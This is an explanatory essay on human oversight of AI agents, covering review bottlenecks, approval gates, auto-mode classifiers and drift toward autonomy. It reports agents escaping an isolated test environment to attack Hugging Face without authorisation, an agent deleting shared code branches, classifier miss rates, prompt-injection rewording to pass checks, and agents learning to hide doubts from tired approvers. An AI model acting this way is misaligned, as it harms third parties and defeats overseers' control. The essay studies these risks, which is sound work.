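In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

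The company mostly closed the gap by relying less on people. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment.

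The work didn't visibly get worse. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or problems may appear later. Bypassing people did save time, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to completion.

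Academic publishing faces the same imbalance. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle, and expects AI will eventually both write and review papers.

Experiments with AI reviewers give some idea of what would be lost. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no human reviewer had, the point was correct 81.8% of the time. But a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46.3% of a human panel's specific criticisms. AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped far more with one another, by 20.9% compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person does, and the members of an all-AI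 panel are more likely to miss the same problems.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. About 54% found the AI reviews useful, and 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught.

### The same agent with and without a person

The most direct way to measure what a person adds is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a person involved. Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) did this in *CowPilot* with a browser extension that shows the user each step the agent proposes. The agent takes the step unless the user objects within five seconds, so the user is on the loop.

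On 27 web tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone. With a user watching and taking an average of only 1.1 of the 7.5 steps, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 89% for users without the agent. An agent running on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded 4% of the time alone and 81% with a user who did almost half the steps, so users would have done better without it.

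The jump from 48% to 95% is large enough to take seriously, even in a small experiment. But the pair beat people working alone by only one or two tasks out of 27, and the "users" were three of the researchers who built the tool. They intervened rarely but had to be ready to object to every step, so we can infer little from the result about an engineer who comes back after two days.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested a looser arrangement, in which a person and a GPT-4o agent work on a shared document and either can message the other at any time. Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, split equally among planning trips, analysing data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The joint result beat what an autonomous agent produced from the original request in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions.

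Part of this advantage is a real benefit of having someone to ask, because the autonomous agent never learned what the person wanted beyond the first request. But the participants rated the results themselves, and people may favour a plan they helped to make.

Talking to a person also uses up steps. When Shao and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the user and limited each session to 30 steps, fewer sessions produced a finished result than when the agent worked alone. In travel planning, the GPT-4o agent finished 87% of plans alone and 74% with the simulated user. The finished plans scored 0.59 out of 1 when it worked alone and 0.67 with the simulated user. If an unfinished plan counts as zero, the agent did slightly better alone, with an average of 0.52 against 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average was higher with the simulated user, at 0.64 against 0.57.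 Real participants always made sure they got a result.

All these agents ran on models from 2024. OpenAI's figures are more recent but don't compare the same agent with and without a person. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says its agents still need a lot of steering on complex work. Some of those interventions may not have been necessary, since a researcher can interrupt because she has changed her mind. A sizeable minority of these tasks apparently succeeded with no intervention.

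A small case study shows how one human intervention can make a later one more useful. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares a review that an AI wrote from papers it had chosen itself with several versions that involved people. For one version, the researchers picked the papers and the AI wrote a draft that left out eleven of them. The researchers could notice this because they had made the selection, whereas someone who saw only the finished text would have had no list to check it against.

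### Open-ended research

Research can take months, while a travel plan takes minutes to write and most people can tell whether they like it. A large part of research is judging whether a line of work is worth continuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

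The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing environment. The organisers stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable version. Even so, the graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents mostly failed at judgment. One planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and neither spent half its budget for model use. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software on one of the two questions,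 failed in nearly all the same ways.

These failures look like good places for sparse intervention. In a few minutes, a researcher could have told an agent to keep exploring or to drop a dataset. But no agent in the experiment got this kind of guidance, so nobody knows how much it would have helped. There were also only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

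### Does the person's contribution last?

Chess is the usual example of a human contribution that didn't last. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, but for some years people working with chess programs could still beat programs playing alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that they won because they were good at directing their programs to look deeply into the right positions.

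That advantage has largely disappeared. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all top-level games end in a draw.

Something similar could happen with web tasks. Users in Ou and colleagues' experiment could contribute a lot because GPT-4o failed at half the tasks. An agent that succeeded at 98% of them would leave users almost nothing to fix, and an impatient user might do more harm than good.

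But in chess, unlike in most work, both players can see everything relevant on the board. The water-main engineer may know things that nobody recorded. A chess program can also play itself millions of times and find out who won each game, while a city can't repeatedly dig up its streets to learn which list of mains was best.

The biggest difference is that the rules of chess define winning, whereas people have to decide how much a hospital matters compared with an ordinary street. An AI may eventually predict the engineer's answer very accurately, and the city could save her time by using the prediction. But the AI would still have to detect when she, or the residents she works for, had changed their minds. Chess therefore gives good reason to expect people's corrections to become less useful as machines improve, but it's a poor guide to how useful it is to ask people what they want.

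### When nothing stops an error

Suppose the autonomous version of the water-main agent relies on an outdated soil map and picks eight of the wrong mains. If someone notices while the list is still a draft, fixing it takes an hour. After the agent has published the tenders, the city has to withdraw them and explain itself to the bidders. After it has awarded the contracts, the city may owe compensation. Once the contractors have replaced eight sound pipes, the city can't get the money back.

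The agent makes one mistake here, but each later step builds on it and makes it harder to undo. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general feature of multi-step agents, because a wrong answer from the underlying model can lead the agent to use the wrong tool and then make further errors that compound.

At the same error rate, a faster system makes more mistakes between checks unless someone checks more often. A clerk who makes four wrong payments a week leaves four for the auditor to find on Friday. A system that works 50 times faster leaves 200.

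Reversibility therefore matters more than the number of steps. An approval gate is most useful just before mistakes become much harder to undo. In this example, that is before the agent publishes the tenders and again before it awards the contracts. Between those points, the agent can make and discard any number of drafts.

Such gates might interrupt an agent less often than one would expect. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so an agent that stopped only for those would pause about eight times in 1,000 actions. However, Claude classified the actions and may have misjudged some. It also looked at each action separately, although a series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. For example, a thousand small, refundable purchases could together leave a company unable to pay its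 staff.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had authorised them to do this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says that on 20 July it shut down the service it used to run training environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. People could stop the system, but they did so about a week after the attack ended, too late to protect Hugging Face.

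An ordinary approval gate probably wouldn't have prevented this. It works only if the agent can't bypass it, and these agents had already escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. A person watching wouldn't have done much better, since METR counted over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. A separate system that the agents couldn't alter might have helped if it had cut off unexpected outside connections and then alerted a person.

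An approval gate would have been more useful against the agent at Anthropic that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Deletion is a single, recognisable action, and the agent wasn't trying to evade controls. If the person who gave the instruction had been shown a list of the branches to approve before deletion, they would have had a fair chance of spotting the misunderstanding, though they might also have clicked "approve" out of habit.

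### Who answers for the result?

When a system with a person in it causes harm, people tend to blame the person. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" and gives examples including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the automation.

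A later case fits the description well. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some responsibility because she had neglected her job, but that job was to spend hours watching a car that rarely needed intervention, which people do badly.

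Taking the person out removes a convenient target for blame. If an autonomous system awards a city's contracts and the wrong streets get dug up, the city can't blame an engineer for approving them. This may push the city to test the system more carefully, but it may also start a long argument in which the city blames the developer's software and the developer blames the goal the city set. Residents who want an explanation may not be able to get one, because no person made the decision.

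An engineer's signature solves this problem only if she could have decided differently. She needs enough time to read the package, access to the options the agent rejected, and the power to refuse without being punished for the delay. If the city gives her ten minutes and expects her to sign, her signature mostly protects the city.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in a 2025 paper that fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed. They reviewed descriptions of AI agents in research, marketing and the news, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much an agent can help, but so do many risks, and they found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

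The paper also describes a false alarm from around 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised that there was no attack. This is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for supervising an agent that sorts photographs, where mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them later. The paper's broader claim rests on reasoning about what could go wrong, not on a comparison of how often harm occurs with and without a person.

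Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy differently from the waiting test. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits that its developers set. A coding agent could do that and still wait for approval before every release. Conversely, an agent that can only send meeting reminders might run for years without waiting for anyone, and their argument gives little reason to forbid it.

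Anthropic objects to requiring a person to approve every action. Its *Trustworthy agents* says that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. But the company wants more monitoring of agents after release, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

These two positions are closer than they sound, since Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for approval of every action and Anthropic doesn't propose removing people entirely. They disagree about whether it is enough that a person can step in. Anthropic thinks it can be. Being able to stop a system that acts without waiting for approval is most useful when harm builds up slowly and visibly, and it helps least when one quick action does all the damage.

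Others hold that some tasks are safer without a person. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, which is too fast for a driver to approve it. Waymo reports that its driverless cars have fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, although the cars still request human advice when they are unsure. When an AI is much more accurate than the people checking it, their corrections can make the result less accurate.

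The software developer Simon Willison thinks that automatically checking each action a coding agent takes, as Claude Code's auto mode does, is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they will stop reading. He points out that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the unwanted action in 11% of cases in a controlled study with 1,053 developers. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, than about accidents. An attacker can keep rewording those instructions until the automatic check lets them through.

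## Do systems with rare human intervention drift toward full autonomy?

A city might begin by having its engineer approve every payment the water-main agent makes, then only the large ones a year later, and none a year after that. This can happen without anyone planning to remove her, because each change saves time and looks reasonable when the city makes it.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that drift toward full autonomy is hard to avoid. The essay contrasts agents with tool AIs, which leave every action to people. Gwern argues that the people who build, buy and compete with these systems push them toward autonomy because agents are worth more money and the freedom to choose their own actions makes them more capable.

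### The economic argument

Amdahl's law, which capped the engineer's speed-up at 20 times, also explains why the pressure to remove people grows as software gets faster. Suppose a decision takes the software nine minutes and a person one minute. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If better software takes only one minute, removing the person saves half. At some point, a firm will accept a replacement that is worse in other ways. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where people are already too slow.

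People also tend to want results more than advice. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often be happy not to drive. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

Companies that sell coding agents now make the same argument. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that human review becomes the bottleneck once agent sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let a model approve the agent's actions complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may arise because busy teams, which have the most to gain from the feature, were more likely to adopt it.

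The pressure toward full autonomy is weaker where speed matters less. For example, the city has no competitor in replacing its mains. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies failing in the same way may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

### The argument from intelligence

Gwern also argues that an agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. It therefore does at least as well as the tool, and better where acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The argument also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show that an agent a company can build this year will beat the tool it already has.

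A system that chooses its own tests can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose pipes of a certain type start to fail at some age between 0 and 100 years, and the city wants to find that age to within about a month. The system can test a pipe aged 50, then one aged 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range, which is about a month. A system that has to learn from pipes picked at random would need on the order of a thousand tests.

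Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and which examples to learn from. It can also search the internet for better examples. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in human games. It became stronger than any human only after playing against itself, which took it into positions the human games didn't contain.

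Some of these choices affect the person in the loop much more than others. Every current language model chooses which words in a text to give weight to, and this doesn't affect whether a payment waits for the engineer's signature. She probably doesn't need to approve which maintenance files an agent reads, either. But an agent that digs up a street to learn how fast its pipes corrode is changing the city as well as gathering data. Gwern's argument from intelligence is therefore a good reason to let a system decide for long intervals what to compute, read and test, but a weaker reason to remove the approval gate before an action the city can't undo.

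A tool that only gives advice can also move toward agency. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a planning tool for the best plan that uses its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. If the engineer asks how to process 100 payments as quickly as possible, the tool's honest answer might well be that she should stop reviewing them.

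### A missile that aims itself

*Cyborgism* gives an example of how systems can drift toward autonomy in small steps. A missile designer can improve accuracy by refining the missile's shape or allowing finer adjustments to its angle before launch. But nobody can predict the wind perfectly, which limits how much these improvements help. To do better, the designer has to install a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight. This delegates a small amount of goal-directed behaviour to the computer and makes the missile much more useful.

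Kees and janus see this as a general problem for anyone who wants useful AI that isn't an agent. Each added piece of agency looks minor, but adding more of them eventually produces an agent. In their view, a system that does the things an agent would do is an agent, even if it only acts on instructions.

As with the AMRAAM missile, though, a person still decides whether to launch. Automating the aiming lengthens the interval after that decision but doesn't remove it. Drift toward agency becomes drift toward full autonomy only if the designers also automate the launch, which better aiming doesn't require.

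### Drexler's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI doesn't have to be an agent. In his model, general capability comes from a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task. One service might forecast pipe breaks, another draft contracts and another check the drafts. If the city needs something new, such as soil maps, a service that develops other services can build it. Agents are one kind of product in this model, and progress doesn't depend on them.

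Drexler also distinguishes between taking part in a process, guiding it and monitoring it, and argues that people can guide and monitor fast AI development from outside its central loop. He sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Amdahl's law supports this view, because strategic decisions take little of the total time. If the engineer spends one hour setting the goals of a project that then runs day and night for a month, removing her saves about 0.1% of the time. Even if AI shortens the rest of the project to a day, removing her saves only 4%.

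One objection, raised in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), is that many complex tasks may not split into separable parts. In the water-main programme, for example, the best way to group streets into contracts depends on which mains the city replaces, and the best choice of mains depends partly on which ones a contractor can replace together. A single agent that handles everything may make these choices better than three services that pass files to each other.

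The AI products companies have built since 2019 partly support both Drexler and Gwern. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a group of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent. Claude Code fits that description because it does a bounded job for a user. But it also chooses its own actions for long stretches, and its underlying model can program, translate, write contracts and plan. Drexler's model fits how companies sell AI, while Gwern was right that customers would want the services to act. This doesn't settle whether people will keep the strategic decisions, because most current agents still work on tasks that a person has chosen.

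### How interventions become training data

Human intervention can also produce the data needed to automate it. Kees and janus warn that even if a person does all the steering, others will always be tempted to record how she does it and automate that too. After a few years, for example, the engineer's answers about hospitals, schools and flooded streets would make a good dataset for predicting her future answers.

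Researchers have used interventions this way for years. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip is. A person watched pairs of clips, each clip a second or two long, and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised making movements that the model predicted the person would pick. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

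In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an AI learn to play Atari games and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe in the game. A second program learned to imitate these blocks and then took over from the person. It prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were simple to recognise, but only reduced their number in a more complex case. The researchers estimated that harder environments would take more human labour than anyone could supply.

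A more recent method, HIL-SERL, trains real robot arms. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley, who published it in 2024, used it for tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task a few dozen times by remote control, and a classifier learns to recognise from camera images whether an attempt has succeeded.
2. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake, the person takes over, steers it back to a good position and lets go.
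3. The software stores the person's corrections with the demonstrations, and the robot's own attempts separately. Each update of the robot's policy draws equally on both collections.
4. The updated policy makes fewer mistakes, so the person takes over less often. By the end of training, she hardly has to intervene.

The robots reached near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice and, on average, succeeded about twice as often as robots trained with earlier methods. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in 2025 that learning from corrections and from the robot's own experience more than doubled its speed on some of the company's hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate.

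The fall in takeovers during this training is good evidence that the robot has improved, because a person watches it the whole time and a classifier separately checks whether each attempt succeeds. When an office worker approves more and more of an agent's requests, that is weaker evidence of improvement, because the worker usually doesn't watch the agent the whole time and there is usually no separate check on whether it succeeded.

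### Penalising whatever comes before an intervention

Someone who watches a robot continuously gets tired, and may also be bad at the task. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan try to reduce both problems with a learning agent that does the task and a gating agent that decides when to call the person.

Earlier methods decided when to call a human by measuring the agent's uncertainty or by imitating when people chose to take over. In a driving simulator, Xue and colleagues found that an uncertainty trigger could miss a car heading in the wrong direction, because uncertainty falls once the agent has visited a dangerous area a few times. A trigger that imitated people's takeovers called for help when the car was driving safely, probably because people are overcautious near hazards.

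The gating agent learns from two human judgments. When it calls the person, she says whether the situation needed her. She then controls the car for a fixed number of steps and says whether this stretch of driving went better than her previous one. From these answers, the gating agent estimates the long-run value of calling her and of leaving the learning agent in control, and picks whichever is higher.

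The learning agent learns from rewards, not by copying the person's driving. It gets −1 for the action just before the gating agent calls the person, and 0 for every other action of its own. Suppose one way of entering a junction leads to a call 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. The expected rewards are −0.2 and −0.02, so the agent learns to prefer the second. Reinforcement learning also passes some of the penalty back to earlier actions that led to the call. If each step of delay reduces a penalty by 1%, a call ten steps later still counts as about −0.90.

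An earlier method called RLIF used the same penalty, but relied on the person to decide when to take over. With both methods, a person who drives badly can still teach a system to drive well, as long as someone or something recognises danger. Xue and colleagues report better safety and performance than earlier methods in simulated driving and walking, including with inexperienced participants.

This method aims for full autonomy, and the trained agent drives without human involvement. But the penalty teaches the agent to avoid calls, which teaches it to avoid danger only if the gating agent recognises danger. If the gating agent consistently overlooks one kind of risky overtaking, the penalty won't teach the learning agent to stop doing it.

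### A model that approves in the person's place

A system can also keep its approval step but replace the human approver with a model of that person. Christiano described an ambitious version, the approval-directed agent, in 2014. For each possible action, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate it if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the water-main agent predicts that the engineer would rate paying a doubtful invoice 4 out of 10 and querying it with the contractor 8, it queries the invoice without her having to see the case.

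Such an agent doesn't pursue a distant goal of its own, and it won't resist correction if it predicts that the overseer would disapprove of resistance. This depends on the prediction being accurate, and the agent will make confident mistakes in situations unlike those in which it learned what the overseer approves of.

Claude Code's auto mode is a narrower version in everyday use. A model that Anthropic calls a classifier can block the agent's actions but doesn't choose them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode in March as an option for some customers. Since 14 August, it has been the default for new sessions on several plans, so the agent no longer asks those users to approve each command unless they change the setting.

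Most actions don't reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow the agent to read files and to edit them inside the project, where users can review and reverse the changes. The classifier compares each remaining action with what the user asked for. According to Anthropic, a quick first stage tends to block, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval, or stops if it's running where it can't prompt anyone.

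Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the two-stage system. On 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together only 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

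In the later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped only 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). The testers stopped six that auto mode would have allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 (89.6%). On these figures, a company loses almost no safety by removing its users from this intervention point.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than self-reports, although people who had seen 50 requests may have differed in other ways, such as working faster. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users.

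Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned these tests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Results also depend heavily on the cases tested. In a separate test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

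Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Whatever their reasons for rejecting plans, they were actively steering the agent at that point. Auto mode removes the requests that users almost always approve and keeps the ones they use to steer the agent. This is a drift toward autonomy when measured by the number of intervention points, but users lose much less control than that measure suggests.

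Replacing human approval with a classifier can also remove a source of corrections for the classifier. Anthropic collected the 52 cases partly from sessions in which an employee had refused an action. If people no longer see requests, they can't refuse them, and developers have to find the classifier's mistakes some other way, such as through audits or after something has gone wrong.

### When careless approvals teach careless work

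All these methods treat a person's response as evidence of what she wants. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a tired overseer could approve quickly without paying attention, especially if the agent's explanation reads well. If developers count approval as success, training would then favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These would make problems harder to notice, so she would approve even more.

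An example with invented numbers shows how little it may take. Suppose an agent can prepare the water-main package in two ways. If it works carefully, 5% of its packages contain errors, and it lists its doubts, which lead the engineer to reject 10% of the sound packages. If it works carelessly, 20% contain errors, but the packages look so tidy that she never rejects a sound one.

| Share of faulty packages she catches | Approval rate, careful | Approval rate, careless | Training favours |
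|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.5% | 84% | careful work |
| 40% | 88.5% | 92% | careless work |

If the engineer's catch rate fell below about 63%, training on her approvals would teach the agent to hide its doubts, even though nobody intended that. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects. If she did about that well, the agent would learn to do this, and the share of packages she approves despite an error would rise from 3% to 12%.

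Nobody has yet observed the whole loop in a deployed agent, but parts of it are familiar. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots validated users more often than people did, and users preferred the chatbots that validated them most. They also worry that agents may learn which failures an overseer is unlikely to inspect.

Developers can weaken the loop by checking approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee, such as planted errors and later audits, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. In the example, the city could score each package a year later by whether the pipes it replaced were in bad condition. That score would favour careful work however tired the engineer was, but it would arrive much later than her signature. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires, for example by becoming more confident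 or easier to skim.

Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models instead of from people. This avoids reviewer fatigue during training, but fatigue can still affect the feedback if the model giving it learned its standards from tired reviewers.

### What slows or reverses the drift

The earlier rule for when to ask, (p − r)L > c, shows the effect of each force. In the payment example, with an agent that errs 2% of the time, asking was worthwhile for losses above 2,000 euros. If a better agent errs only 0.6% of the time, the threshold rises to 30,000 euros. As the agent improves, approval is justified only for larger and larger decisions, but some approvals remain justified until the agent errs less often than the human reviewer. Even then, the city may want to ask what she prefers.

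**Liability** has the opposite effect because it raises L. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to limit what the agent can promise or buy. But if an employee's signature shifts the blame to that employee, liability may preserve only an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

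Incidents with automated systems have led to automatic limits more often than to more human approval. In August 2012, faulty software lost Knight Capital, a US trading firm, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The US securities regulator later fined the firm for inadequate safeguards. The regulator's rules require brokers to have automatic controls that stop excessive or mistaken orders before they reach the market. They don't require a person to approve each trade, a requirement that would have ended high-frequency trading. People keep control by setting a few limits in advance, and the software trades within them.

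A developer that is worried enough can choose to slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause gave the company time for repairs, but a pause doesn't by itself involve people again in the decisions agents make once work resumes.

**Staged autonomy** does the most to limit drift, because it lets people withdraw a system's independence after granting it. California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering rides to the public. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended the company's driverless permits but let it continue testing with safety drivers. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval within a session after repeated blocks.

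Withdrawing autonomy works only if people can still do the job. Cruise could put drivers back in its cars because plenty of people know how to drive, but the city might struggle to replace an engineer who retired five years ago.
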